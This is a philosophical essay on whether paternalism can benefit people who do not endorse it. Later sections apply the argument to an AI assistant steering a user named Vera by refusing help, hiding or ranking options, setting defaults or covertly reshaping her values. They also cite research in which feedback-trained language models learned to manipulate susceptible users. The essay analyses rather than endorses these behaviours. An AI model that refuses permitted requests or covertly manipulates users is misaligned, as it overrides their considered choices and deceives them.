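Wolfe suggests that it might be desirable in principle for a government to suppress racist thinking, or at least its expression, because the racists themselves would be better off. Dworkin could support such a policy, but for the sake of the people whom racists injure. Suppose an anti-discrimination law forces a restaurant owner to serve black customers in 1964, and he obeys to stay out of court. Twenty years later he is ashamed of his old opinions and counts some of those customers among his friends. Legal penalties started the change, but it is hard to believe that his new view is not really his, or that the friendships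 do him no good.

Dworkin could answer that he never required convictions to be free of all influence, only that the influence leave a person able to judge. Everyone is influenced by something, but some influences preserve that ability and others damage it. The restaurant owner might pass this test, since the law put him in a position to learn something about people he had refused to meet.

This answers the charge that any limit must be arbitrary, but unreflective convictions raise another problem. Suppose the man whose employer sends him to a museum comes to like museums without thinking much about it. By Dworkin's first condition, his approval does not count. But his earlier opinion that museums are boring was no more reflective, since he picked it up at school. If unreflective approval cannot make museums good for him, it is unclear why it should make Saturdays in front of the television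 good for him. If Dworkin requires reflection only for changes that other people bring about, he needs a reason for the difference. If he requires it everywhere, people have endorsed much less of their lives than he supposed, and the constraint protects much less.

The reason for the difference may be that the employer is aiming at a particular result and the school was not. But Clayton's discussion of subsidies suggests that this explanation would discount too many endorsements. If people cannot take full credit for a way of life because a government subsidised it, the same is true when a philanthropist or an evangelist pays to make it attractive. Yet most liberals, including Dworkin, want people to be free to promote their own ideals, and do not think that everyone who is converted has been wronged.

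Dworkin also considered a gentler policy, in which schools and other institutions keep bad ways of life out of sight so that nobody thinks of choosing them. He objected that this assumes a standard for good lives that is independent of the circumstances in which people should choose. The challenge model has no such standard, since on that model living well means responding well to the right circumstances. Wolfe replies that Dworkin rejects transcendent standards of this kind but cannot avoid using them. Wolfe's reply gets some support from Dworkin's remark, quoted in Clayton's article, that a challenge is more valuable if it offers "a more exciting, diverse, complex, and creative life". Someone who can rank challenges this way has at least part of a standard for deciding which circumstances people should face.

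### Adaptive preferences

Liberals themselves discount some sincere approval because of where it came from. Jon Elster's book on adaptive preferences, *Sour Grapes* (1983), takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox does not notice or intend this change in what he wants. Elster distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, as an injured dancer does if she takes up teaching and sets out to care about it.

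People usually cite adaptive preferences to argue for intervention, as in the case of a woman who is content without an education because her family taught her that learning is not for people like her. But an intervention can produce adaptive preferences too. A woman required by law to attend the opera every Thursday evening has a strong incentive to find something to like there. If she says after three seasons that she has come to value it, she may have learned to hear what is good in the music, or she may only have adapted to the requirement. An official who dismisses the first woman's contentment as adaptation cannot consistently accept the operagoer's at face value.

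An obvious test is to remove the constraint and see whether the person's attitude changes. If the government repeals the law and the operagoer keeps her Thursday seat, her approval was probably more than resignation. The fox would presumably eat the grapes if someone lowered the branch. We can also consider what the first woman would think of learning if her family stopped discouraging her and a college offered her a place.

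It is not decisive in either case. The operagoer may keep going out of habit or because her friends now go on Thursdays. The other woman may turn down the place because she is 50 and frightened of looking foolish, although she would have loved it at 20. People also give up things they really value when support disappears, as many do with exercise when a class closes. Still, a paternalist who never relaxes the pressure has no good way to know whether she has produced endorsement, and the longer the pressure lasts, the less confident she should be that she has.

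### Nudges that form preferences

Nudges apply much less pressure, so they might seem to avoid the problem. A nudge, in the sense Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized, is a small change in how options are presented that leaves all of them available. *Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2022) uses the example of an office cafeteria where many people plan to eat healthily but buy a chocolate bar when they pass the sweets on an empty stomach. A manager who moves the vegetables to the front and the sweets out of the way is practising means paternalism, because people then buy what they had planned to buy.

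The justification fails if they had no such plan. Some people buy sweets under one layout and vegetables under the other, and have no settled preference independent of the layout. Economists call such preferences endogenous because the choice situation helps to create them. The nudge then has no earlier preference to satisfy. L. A. Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 that it is enough if people who afterwards learn what the manager did agree that it was in their interest.

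Fabian and Dold reject this because it permits a stronger form of paternalism, manipulating people on the ground that they will be glad of it. They discuss a proposal to give diners smaller plates, on the theory that large ones create an illusion about portion size. Customers were reportedly just as satisfied with the smaller plates. But there is also evidence that diners take plate size as a norm for how much it is appropriate to eat. The smaller plates may therefore have introduced a bias instead of removing one, and customers' satisfaction would not reveal the difference. The piano lessons raise the same difficulty, because a person's approval of an intervention is weak evidence that it was justified if the intervention may have produced that approval.

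Their alternative is to nudge people only toward what they call agentic preferences, meaning preferences that are stable, reasonable and autonomous, and that contribute to the person's well-being. People form them by trial and error. Someone who would like to be an astronaut might join a gymnastics club and take a course in astrochemistry. If she keeps skipping gymnastics and doesn't mind, she probably has little motivation to be an astronaut. If she loves the chemistry, she might try working as a research assistant. Over time she brings together the person she is, the person she would like to be and the person she thinks she ought to be, guided largely by how her choices make her feel.

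The account also draws on self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, which distinguishes several stages between coercion and doing something for its own sake. Dworkin's pianist could pass through all of them. At eight he practises under duress, and at ten he does it to please his parents. At fourteen he thinks that playing well is worthwhile, though practising is still a chore. At seventeen it is part of his friendships, because he plays in a band, and at 25 he plays for the love of it. Endorsement in Dworkin's sense begins at fourteen, when he recognises the value of playing, even though he does not yet enjoy it. His obedience at ten does not count as endorsement, even if he practised without complaint.

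Fabian and Dold's proposal is better than asking people afterwards whether they approve, because it looks for a preference that has survived much experience. But it relies heavily on feelings, which adaptation can also produce. On the theory they use, people become depressed when they fall short of their ideals and feel better as they approach them. A woman who has learned to expect very little may already meet her ideals, and so have nothing to feel bad about. Fabian and Dold could reply that people also need autonomy, competence and close relationships, and that a narrow life will leave some of these needs unmet whatever she has come to expect. That is plausible, but these needs then serve partly as a list of objective goods.

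The account also gives more support to nudges that follow a preference than to nudges that create one. Thaler and Sunstein describe training that makes employees aware that they should save more for retirement, and they use the resulting preferences to justify a higher default savings rate, so the employees' judgment comes before the default. If the employer sets the default first and the employees approve of it ten years later, they may have learned that saving suits them, or they may just have got used to smaller pay packets.

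### Tests for genuine endorsement

These arguments support the following tests of whether approval that other people helped to produce is genuine endorsement.

- The person judges that the thing is valuable, and has not merely stopped resisting it or started to enjoy it. This follows from Dworkin's definition, though Fabian and Dold rely more on motivation and feeling.
- She would reconsider if she met good reasons against it. This is the least controversial test, since even people who do not care how a conviction began usually want its holder to be able to revise it.
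- The method left her able to judge, and did not reward her for reaching one conclusion. Dworkin thought that criminal threats always fail this test. Proast and the case of the restaurant owner suggest that some pass.
- She knows of real alternatives, and her approval would last if the pressure stopped. The second part is disputable, because people sometimes abandon things they value when they lose support, and keep up things they don't value out of habit.
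- She would still approve if she learned how she had come to do so. Paul and Sunstein treat something close to this as sufficient, while Fabian and Dold think that manipulation could pass it.
- She approves while she still has the good, and not only afterwards. This is the most disputed test, because the child who gave up the piano at twelve and valued the lessons at forty would fail it.

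## How much paternalism the requirement rules out

Even if the endorsement constraint is true and people can tell genuine endorsement from the other kinds, a government could do a great deal to its citizens for their own good. The constraint applies only to benefiting people by giving them something valuable in itself. Much actual paternalism has a different aim or works without overriding anyone's convictions.

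### Preventing an early death

A helmet law doesn't need people's endorsement because, like closing a beach during a shark alert, it benefits them only by keeping them alive. It may give a rider who would otherwise die at 24 fifty more years of friends, work and riding, most of which he will endorse. Dworkin's requirement of a reasonable lifespan also makes the early death a loss, apparently even if the rider does not care about living to old age.

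Saving someone's life can still raise a problem about endorsement, because extra years are good for a person only if she values enough of what they contain. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness is given a transfusion she had refused, recovers, and believes for the rest of her life that she should have died. On the constitutive view, she still benefits from whatever she goes on to value, such as her children's company. But if ethical integrity has the priority Dworkin gave it, she may have gained nothing, because she thinks the life she is living is wrong for her.

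### Serving goals people already hold

Means paternalism largely satisfies the constraint, because it helps people get what they already value. A driver who leaves his seat belt off because he thinks he will never crash still wants to stay alive. Sarah Conly defends a coercive version in *Against Autonomy* (2013), including a ban on cigarettes. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* explains that she does not regard this as perfectionism, since it serves the person's own goals.

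The requirement is hard to apply because people have many goals and may never have ranked them. A man might want to live to 90 and also want a fried breakfast every morning. If he says health matters more to him but keeps ordering the breakfast, he may be choosing badly by his own standards, or he may only be saying what he thinks his doctor wants to hear. An official who bans the breakfast might be serving the man's goals or replacing them, and it is possible that neither the man nor the official knows which.

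Describing goals very generally makes the problem worse. In a note to *Liberalism and Paternalism*, Wolfe imagines Dworkin defending a ban on unsafe ski runs as volitional paternalism, on the ground that skiers want to enjoy themselves and do not want to die. Wolfe answers that people searching for the best way of life also want a good one, so by the same reasoning they do not need to consider immoral ways of life. The two cases seem different. The skier would probably agree that the run is dangerous if he saw the accident figures, while the woman who thinks opera worthless disagrees about what a good life contains. But the man with his breakfast falls somewhere between the skier and the woman.

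Ben-Moshe instead asks whose values make the person's judgment a mistake. In his example, a riding accident has paralysed Mr R., who will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days after the accident, once his doctors have explained his prognosis, he tells his wife that he wants the ventilator disconnected. But two years earlier he had told her he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse the request can therefore appeal to values Mr R. has long lived by. Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism and thinks it is easier to justify than imposing society's values on Mr R., especially if he could come to accept his old values again by thinking it through.

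The endorsement constraint does not settle the case in the intern's favour, because Mr R. currently sees no value in the life she wants him to have. Whether he would benefit depends on whether he will value being with his wife and children again. His earlier statement is some evidence that he will, but he made it before he knew what it was like to be paralysed.

### People without firm convictions

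Suppose a young man spends every evening watching whatever is on television, with no opinion about whether it is worthwhile, and his family makes him join a choir. Under the endorsement constraint, the singing is worth nothing to him in itself until he endorses it. The same was true of the television, so he has lost nothing by giving it up. If there is even a small chance that he will come to value the choir, the constraint seems to favour making him go. It hinders paternalism only when people have convictions about what they are doing now.

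The example is slightly artificial, since most people would say that relaxing in the evening is worth something. But Arneson makes a similar point about whole lives. In a passage Sládeček quotes, he suggests that coercion may push someone towards a way of life she comes to affirm, when she would otherwise have drifted from one set of goals to another without really affirming any.

Sládeček replies that a woman may value drifting while she is single and a more focused life once she has a family, and that she need not regard the earlier years as wasted. This is true of her, but she endorses the way she lives, so she isn't the kind of drifter Arneson had in mind. Sládeček also says that someone can think difficult achievements more valuable than drinking beer on the couch without agreeing that anyone may take away the beer. This point concerns consent, and coercion might still benefit someone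 who hasn't consented to it.

### Subsidies, taxes and fines

Clayton describes a policy that humanists might propose if they thought religious lives were less successful than many others because they rest on false beliefs. The government would subsidise worthwhile secular activities and compensate people whose background had given them no fair opportunity to take part in them, but it would not close any churches. A believer who would spend any extra money entirely on worship could not claim compensation.

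Under Dworkin's theory of equality this is unfair to the believer, because society devotes more resources to his secular neighbour's goals than to his. Clayton argues, however, that it does not deprive him of anything Dworkin valued under the heading of identification. Nobody forces him to live in a way he rejects, and every way of life remains available, although some now cost more. A woman might leave her chapel for a subsidised humanist society after comparing the two carefully. If the humanists are right about religion, she then has a better life and endorses it.

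Dworkin might say that a government subsidy usurps a person's task of working out what is valuable, but on Clayton's argument a rich evangelist who pays for free suppers at the chapel would then be usurping it too. A liberal could reply that a ban on private encouragement would interfere with how the evangelist lives, whereas a government has no life of its own to lead. But Clayton points out that this would make the evangelist's generosity something the law merely tolerates, while most liberals think the evangelist is doing nothing wrong. Clayton concludes that public and private subsidies "stand or fall together".

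The government is also spending the believer's own taxes, and it usually has far more money than any evangelist. These differences are good reasons to worry about fairness and the concentration of influence, but they do not show that the woman fails to benefit.

The point extends to penalties. Voigt observes that even a seat-belt law leaves people the option of driving without a belt and only attaches a fine to it. If the constraint permits governments to change what things cost, it is hard to see why it should permit subsidized opera tickets but not a very small fine for staying at home. Dworkin's worry about threats would apply to a fine large enough to distort people's judgment, but also to a large enough subsidy.

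The constraint does limit what such policies can achieve. A woman who goes to the opera only for the free wine, or only to avoid a £20 fine, gains nothing from the music until she sees some value in it. So changing what things cost, or the order in which a library or an AI system lists them, benefits people only if some of them come to value what they try.

A policy that respects people's convictions more than a ban does may still treat some of them worse. Voigt notes that a poor smoker who cannot quit pays a tobacco tax without getting any healthier, so a complete ban might be better for equality.

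### Dworkin on choices that others have narrowed

In "Foundations of Liberal Equality", Dworkin considered several kinds of paternalism that do not force people into activities they despise. Surgical paternalism stops people from doing something because it is bad for them. Substitute paternalism stops them from doing something because of the valuable things they are likely to do instead. Cultural paternalism is gentler and keeps bad options out of people's minds.

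Suppose a government wants nobody to become a monk. A surgical paternalist would ban monasteries because she thinks monastic life harms the monks. A substitute paternalist would ban them because a man who cannot be a monk may become a doctor instead, which he also thinks is valuable work. A cultural paternalist would leave the monasteries open but keep schoolboys from ever hearing of them.

The endorsement constraint does little to rule out any of these policies. If monastic life were bad for the man, he could gain by avoiding it without endorsing anything new. If he endorses medicine, his work as a doctor can benefit him even though he would have preferred the monastery. The schoolboy has no conviction about monasteries to override.

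Dworkin's idea of integrity gives him a better reply to the two bans. He held that a life without integrity cannot be better for a person than a life with it, and a doctor who believes all his life that he should have been a monk lacks integrity. But the reply does not apply to a man who was equally drawn to medicine and the monastery, or to one who is glad by 40 that he became a doctor.

It does not help the schoolboy either, since he may grow up to lead a life he wholeheartedly believes in. Dworkin argued instead that a challenge is no more valuable when it has been "narrowed, simplified and bowdlerized by others in advance", as Sládeček quotes him. Sládeček reads Dworkin as holding that restrictions would be wrong even if nobody disputed the list of human goods. On this reading, living well involves the skill of responding to one's circumstances, and people have less chance to use that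 skill when others have already removed the wrong answers.

This is a persuasive objection to hiding a way of life from people. The boy has missed a chance to judge monastic life for himself, and he does not know that he has missed it. But the objection seems too strong as a general claim about challenges. A recovering gambler who passes three betting shops on his way home has a harder evening than one who passes none, but it would be strange to call his evening more valuable. Everyone also chooses from options that other people have narrowed. Nobody in Brooklyn can now lead a life of courtly chivalry, and Dworkin did not think that made life there less of a challenge. Dworkin would have to explain why it matters whether someone removed an option on purpose. The intention may well affect whether they treated the person with respect, but the person faces the same choices either way.

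The objection has least force against subsidies, because they often give people options they did not have. A cheap theatre ticket widens the challenge for someone who could never have afforded a seat. Clayton suggests that a perfectionist could accept the whole challenge model and ask the government to give everyone equal access to valuable challenges. Dworkin's argument against this is that what is good for a person depends partly on whether she has a just share of resources, so a government cannot decide what is good for people before working out what justice requires. Clayton answers that we can ask what would benefit people if they all had equal access to it, and that education and art are plausible answers. If Clayton is right, Dworkin's arguments count against policies that hide or forbid options but do not rule out policies that add them.

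### Pressure from the state and pressure at home

Sládeček instead looks for a limit in who applies the pressure. He takes an example from Hurka about a professional philosopher who believes that reading philosophy is the best thing he could be doing, but watches television because he is weak-willed. His wife forces or tricks him into reading, and he may later be grateful to her. Hurka uses the case to show that coercion can strengthen a good motive that someone already has. Sládeček accepts that the wife may turn off the television, but he would object if the police did it.

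Sládeček explains this by how much licence a person gives to those close to him and how much he is willing to give to the state, not by the wife knowing her husband better. The state may know that the man needs a vaccine while his wife has read on "obscure internet forums" that vaccines are dangerous. People can also accept a public policy without personally valuing what it promotes, as when someone who never visits old buildings agrees that the government should preserve them.

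This seems a sensible limit on governments, but it has little to do with endorsement. The philosopher already endorses reading, so he benefits from it just as much no matter who turned off the television. Under the constraint, if he thought reading was worthless, his wife's efforts would be as futile as those of the police. Sládeček's limit is closer to a requirement of consent. It also gives people less protection from their families, who may be harder to resist than officials. Sládeček does say that pressure of this kind is often immoral when its aim is to dominate someone or keep them dependent.

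### Arneson's defence of hard paternalism

Those who reject the constraint altogether must limit paternalism in some other way or accept no limits on it. Arneson, arguing mainly against the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, claims that hard paternalism is sometimes justified. Feinberg held that competent adults have sovereignty over choices that chiefly affect themselves, and he accepted interference only when a choice was not voluntary enough.

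Arneson's first objection, as Xian and Mao present it in *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, is that no right to personal sovereignty can be absolute. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that makes everyone live by one religion both infringe personal sovereignty, but to vastly different degrees. His second objection is that a choice can be voluntary and still be unreasonable. Someone who is alert, fully informed and aware of the danger may decide not to wear a seat belt. A soft paternalist has to let him, and Arneson thinks this gives voluntariness far too much importance.

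Arneson's main example is a young man called Tom who wants to kill himself over a trivial disappointment, such as someone else adopting the pet rabbit he wanted. Tom is not mentally ill, and nobody has deceived him. He knows that if he lives he will forget the disappointment and have a normal life, but he doesn't want that life now. On Feinberg's view, Tom's choice is voluntary and nobody may stop him. Arneson finds this unacceptable and proposes a "secular sanctity of life doctrine", on which being alive is normally a precious opportunity that people have a duty to use well. The doctrine does not condemn a terminally ill patient who chooses to die, because pain and disease have destroyed most of what made the opportunity valuable.

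Feinberg's defenders could doubt that someone like Tom is possible. Most people would take a wish to die over a rabbit as strong evidence that something was wrong with his judgment, and would stop him on those grounds. But even if Tom is as Arneson describes him, a believer in the endorsement constraint can agree with Arneson that stopping him does him good, because Tom himself expects a normal life and will presumably value much of it. The case is a problem for people who believe in an absolute right to decide, but not for Dworkin's claim about what benefits a person.

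### Good and bad choosers

Arneson objects, on grounds of distributive justice, that a ban on paternalism favours good choosers over bad ones. In a phrase that Voigt quotes, he says that anti-paternalism "looks to be an ideology of the good choosers". Bad choosers may gain a lot from protection that good choosers seldom need, and they tend to have worse lives already. If benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, this is an extra reason for restricting bad options.

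Voigt discusses a practical application by Lynn Jansen and Steven Wall, who would keep people out of medical trials whose risks are too high for the expected benefits, even if they consent. Critics have answered that some volunteers understand the risks and want to help other patients. The endorsement constraint strengthens this objection, because a volunteer who values contributing to research loses something she endorses when the rule excludes her, and she may see no value in being safer.

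The argument also applies only where the resulting inequality would be unfair. Jansen and Wall say that a society that permits gambling houses treats reckless gamblers unfairly even if they are responsible for their losses. Voigt replies that if they are responsible, their losses are fair under the theories of equality at issue, so equality provides no reason to close the gambling houses. She prefers Arneson's answer that people owe much of their skill at choosing to luck.

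The policy may also insult the people it is supposed to help. Jansen and Wall think a general rule avoids this because it does not single anyone out. Voigt is not convinced, because anyone who wanted the forbidden option will realise that the lawmakers thought it foolish to want it.

Arneson himself gives several reasons for restraint. Laws are blunt, so they will restrict some good choosers who do not need protecting, and officials may administer them badly or corruptly. Publicly classifying people as bad choosers also makes them feel worse about themselves and less capable of running their lives. These reasons would carry less weight if a government could protect each person accurately and discreetly, but his remaining reason would still apply. He thinks autonomy is itself an objective good, so coercion makes a person's life worse in one respect even when it improves it in others.

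### Autonomy as an objective good

Xian and Mao argue that this last reason in effect restores the constraint Arneson had rejected. Arneson defines an autonomous person as one who "pursues and achieves goals that she adopts for herself after reflective scrutiny". On this definition, a person cannot be autonomous without reflectively endorsing her goals, whereas she can be healthy without ever having thought about health. Xian and Mao conclude that if autonomy is important enough to restrain paternalism, endorsement is no longer just one consideration among others.

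The objection is important, but it does not show that Arneson contradicts himself. He denies that a person must have a positive attitude *toward a good* to benefit from it. Autonomy requires her to have attitudes toward her goals, but she could have those while thinking autonomy itself worthless. A good can consist partly of attitudes, as friendship arguably does, without every other good depending on them.

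The two views also give different results when someone is forced into an activity she does not endorse. Suppose again that opera is worth 6 to a woman who does not endorse it, and that it replaces quiz shows worth 4. If she loses autonomy worth 1 by being forced to go, Arneson can say that she is better off by 1. If she loses autonomy worth 3, she is worse off by 1. Under the endorsement constraint, the opera is worth nothing to her in itself, so she could not gain from it even if coercion did not reduce her autonomy. For Arneson, her judgment makes paternalism harder to justify but does not rule it out. That fits his comparison of seat belts with theocracy, since a seat-belt law takes away very little of a driver's autonomy, while a theocracy takes away a great deal of its citizens' autonomy.

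Xian and Mao are more convincing when they say that a list of goods does not settle how much each is worth. If Arneson gives autonomy enough weight to prevent nearly all interference with people's considered goals, his theory will differ little in practice from one with an endorsement constraint. If he gives it much less, a government that is confident about the other goods on the list could justify a lot of coercion.

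Joseph Raz, the best-known liberal perfectionist, also treats autonomy as an objective good, but he defines it differently. For him, autonomy requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation. Xian and Mao point out that these are external conditions and general capacities, not attitudes toward particular goals, so they think Raz can value autonomy without bringing back the endorsement constraint. He accepts paternalism as long as it respects autonomy and is "confined to the creation of the conditions of autonomy".

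The two definitions give different results when someone endorses an activity only after being compelled to do it. If the reluctant operagoer comes to love opera in her third season and adopts it as a goal after careful thought, she is then autonomous in pursuing it by Arneson's definition, but by Raz's the law that still compels her to attend limits her independence, however much she enjoys the evening. On the other hand, Raz's account makes it easy to justify teaching a child to read against his will, because he will need to read to have an adequate range of options as an adult, whether or not he ever values reading for its own sake.

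## Which kinds of AI steering the argument blocks

The endorsement constraint rules out some kinds of AI steering more clearly than others. Steering here means deliberately influencing what a user does or values. An AI assistant does this by different methods from governments, which influence how people live mainly through laws, taxes and schools.

Suppose Vera, a 48-year-old translator, decides to live alone in a remote cottage. She has had close friends and a marriage. After several years of thought, she has concluded that close friendship adds nothing of value to a life like hers, and she wants to spend her time on work, walking and books. She asks her AI assistant to help her find the cottage and withdraw politely from her social life. Based on years of conversations with her, the assistant predicts that two or three close friends would make her life objectively better.

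Suppose also that the assistant is right that friendship is an objective good. On Arneson's view, the friendships would then benefit Vera whatever she thought of them. On Dworkin's constitutive view, they would benefit her only if she came to value them. The negative endorsement condition gives the same result as Dworkin's view here, if her reflection was as clear and well informed as it seems.

### Refusing to help

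The assistant could decline to search for cottages and tell her why. This does not in itself impose a good on her, since it gives her no friends and only makes the solitary life harder to arrange. If another assistant or an estate agent will help, she loses an afternoon, but the refusal could stop her from carrying out the plan if every assistant follows the same policy and landlords deal only with assistants.

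Under the constraint, the refusal benefits Vera only if she ends up with something she values. If she stays in town and puts up with her neighbours' dinners, she has lost a life she endorsed and gained nothing from the dinners themselves. Even some people who reject the constraint would reach much the same conclusion, because friendship consists partly of caring about the other person, and someone who sits through dinners waiting to go home hasn't made friends.

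*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) defines assistance as helping people advance the plans and projects that matter to them. By that standard, the refusal is not assistance. But a company need not help with everything its customers want to do, and it may refuse for reasons unrelated to Vera's good, for example because her elderly father depends on her visits. The constraint defeats only the claim that the refusal is for her own benefit.

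### Ranking, hiding and defaults

A gentler assistant might search for homes but list a shared house first and put the cottages on the third page. This only changes how much effort each option takes, and the difference is tiny. Like a subsidised opera ticket, the ranking might lead someone to try a life that she comes to value, and the constraint does not forbid that.

It probably won't have much effect on Vera, who knows what she is looking for. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) points out that large and systematic effects of presentation are hard to find, and that experience weakens at least one of the best-known ones. He also cites an analysis that found no remaining evidence for nudging after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

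Ranking may matter more for someone who is still working out how to live. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows a distinction from Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People *opt* for a way of life when they face the choice and take it up as their own, *convert* when someone coerces them into a new outlook, and *drift* when circumstances or inertia carry them along. Vera has opted for solitude. A 22-year-old graduate who always accepts the first suggestion may drift into a sociable life without ever facing the alternative. Ji accepts that such a life may turn out well but objects to the way the graduate entered it. If the graduate comes to value the life, the endorsement constraint cannot support that objection, but Dworkin's idea that people should work out life's value for themselves can.

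Hiding the cottages is more serious. If Vera concludes that none are available and settles in town, she loses something she values, and the company she gets instead does not in itself benefit her. The constraint therefore counts against hiding them from her. But it offers little protection to a user who has no view about solitude yet, just as it offers little to the schoolboy who never hears of monasteries.

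The argument can block some defaults and allow others. Suppose the assistant manages Vera's calendar and accepts every invitation unless she tells it not to. Each cancellation takes a few seconds, but on some evenings she will forget and go to a dinner she sees no point in. The default then has the same result as force, because she receives a supposed good without endorsing it. Koralus makes the related complaint that when pension schemes enrol people automatically, those who never read the form can get their choice back only by spending time and attention on it.

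He considers two alternatives for pensions: leaving people out unless they opt in, or making everyone choose before going any further. Similarly, the assistant could decline invitations by default or ask Vera about each one, but asking every time would interrupt the quiet she moved for. An assistant that handles invitations has to do something with them, so the constraint favours the default that fits her convictions, which is to decline.

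### Changing what she wants

The assistant could also try to change Vera's values. Over two years it recommends novels about friendships formed late in life, asks about people she has met, and replies a little more warmly when she mentions these people than when she describes a day alone. At 50 she has three close friends and thinks she was wrong about solitude.

This method produces the endorsement itself, so the constraint blocks it only if her endorsement fails the tests for being genuine. One test is whether she would still approve after learning how her endorsement came about. She might read the old conversations and be furious with the company that built the assistant but still love her friends. The friendships would then benefit her, even if the company had wronged her.

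Anyone who designs an assistant to improve people's lives therefore has the same reason as other paternalists to secure people's approval. They also have a better opportunity to do so than a government has, because an assistant can talk to each user every day.

Two recent experiments suggest that chatbots can change people's values, at least slightly. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations made people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient, whichever the experimenters had chosen, and that the shift persisted after 14 days. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people spent up to ten minutes with a chatbot that acted as a thinking partner and neither named any values nor argued for anything. Their reported priorities moved towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more than those of a control group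 that used AI without interacting with it, but this shift had faded by the next task.

Neither experiment resembles two years of influence tailored to one person, and a change in how people rate moral cases is much smaller than a change of mind about how to live. But even a brief shift could matter if it came on the afternoon Vera had to decide whether to sign the lease.

### How an assistant differs from a state

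An assistant cannot fine or imprison Vera, so Dworkin's worry that threats corrupt people's judgment rarely applies. She can also switch to another assistant far more easily than she could emigrate. These differences make AI steering look milder than paternalistic law.

But the ability to leave protects her less than it seems to. She will not leave over steering she has not noticed, and a new assistant would lack the old one's years of notes about her. *The Model and the Tree*, a Cosmos Institute essay on whether happiness can be optimised, concedes that people may be able to avoid any single nudge but denies that they can avoid an environment full of personalised ones.

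Some users also defer to an AI without any threat. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude in *Who's in Charge?* and found users who called it "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Severe cases of the problems they studied were rare. Even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but Claude has so many users that this still affects many people.

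A law usually applies to everyone, whether or not they need it. Cass Sunstein's *Brave New World?* (2024) cites evidence that calorie labels affect people who already have self-control more than people who lack it. A tailored system could leave Vera alone and prompt only the lonely man who keeps meaning to ring his brother.

But tailoring also helps a system find the people it can exploit. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else. Training on real people's approval would create the same incentive, although the simulated users were cruder than real people.

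Mill's argument from knowledge is also weaker against an assistant than against officials, though the argument from endorsement is unaffected. Vera's assistant may remember her medical history, her spending and what she said on her worst evenings, and it might predict better than she can whether she would be lonely by February. But a record of what she has done may reveal little about the person she is trying to become, and facts about Vera alone do not settle whether friendship is worth having for someone like her.

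### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein thinks AI's advantage in knowledge could make people both better off and freer. He proposes "choice engines", systems that ask people about their circumstances and preferences and recommend what to choose. Many people neglect their future selves, and might reject a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but would save them $8,000 in fuel over ten years. A choice engine could work out the saving and label the options Good, Better and Best, while leaving every other car on sale.

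Sunstein uses pension plans to illustrate degrees of paternalism. An engine that only provides a menu need not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one makes bad plans harder to choose, for example by requiring extra clicks or showing an "Are you sure?" message. A highly paternalistic one allows only the plan it rates best. Sunstein generally prefers to preserve freedom of choice, partly because people differ so much, but he thinks a large enough gain in welfare can override that preference.

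Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity as well as improve welfare. He does not think they are safe by default, so he wants legal safeguards. The earlier paper warns that they may rely on crude information, have biases of their own, or serve designers who want people's money. Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, and it supplied ten techniques along with some remarks about ethics.

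The endorsement constraint gives little reason to object to the car recommendation, which is means paternalism, since the buyer already wants to save money. Vera's case is different because she disagrees with the assistant about what would be good for her future self, rather than neglecting that self. A choice engine that kept to her goals would find her a cottage and perhaps ask whether she had budgeted for heating.

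But an engine's designers could also classify her solitude as a bias. Sunstein's list of biases includes unrealistic optimism and an excessive preference for the status quo, and the designers could easily describe a woman who expects to be happy alone as unrealistically optimistic. The engine would then be replacing her goals while its designers claimed that it served them.

### McCord's objection

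Choice engines are supposed to recommend what people would choose if they had enough information and no biases. In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to "Liberal AI", Brendan McCord objects that the engine has to decide what counts as a bias, and so sets the standard by which it corrects people. Users may feel that they are becoming more rational when they are only coming to agree with the engine.

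His main objection is that relying on choice engines for years may weaken people's judgment. Sunstein concentrates on Mill's argument from knowledge, but Mill also thought that people develop judgment by choosing, as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who lets an engine make every important decision for a decade may get excellent results and still have every option open to her, but she may no longer be able to tell whether the engine is right. As her judgment worsens, deferring makes more sense, so she gets even less practice.

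McCord describes this as a difference between agency, the capacity to get what one wants, and autonomy, deciding for oneself what to want. He thinks choice engines can increase agency while eroding autonomy. As early evidence, he cites a study in which school students who used ChatGPT did 48% better on practice work but 17% worse when they took an exam without it. The result suggests that people can lose a skill by delegating it, but the ability to choose how to live may not decay in the same way as academic skills.

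The objection also seems stronger for some decisions than for others. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see their situation accurately or to live by their values. They do not think that using satellite navigation and forgetting how to steer by the stars disempowers anyone. Choosing a refrigerator is closer to navigation, while deciding whether to live alone takes judgment that people have good reason to keep. McCord could answer that people learn to make large decisions by making small ones. That is plausible to a degree, but someone who spends less time comparing refrigerators may have more time to think about her life. Koralus, who shares many of McCord's worries about autonomy, also warns that people who face too many complex decisions without help can lose their agency.

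McCord's objection applies to cases that the endorsement constraint allows. Suppose a recommendation engine gives a user only what she endorses, but after ten years she judges everything by standards she absorbed from it. Each recommendation satisfies the constraint. But if McCord is right, the user can no longer weigh reasons against the engine's advice, so her endorsement has gradually become less genuine.

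### Rewarding a system for later approval

An assistant might change Vera's values even if nobody designed it to improve her life. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding them for responses that people approve of. Suppose a developer rewards Vera's assistant for how highly she rates her life several years later. The table gives invented scores for a year of each kind of life.

| What the assistant does | Score by her present values | Score by the values she would have after steering |
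|---|---|---|
| Helps her live alone | 8 | 1 |
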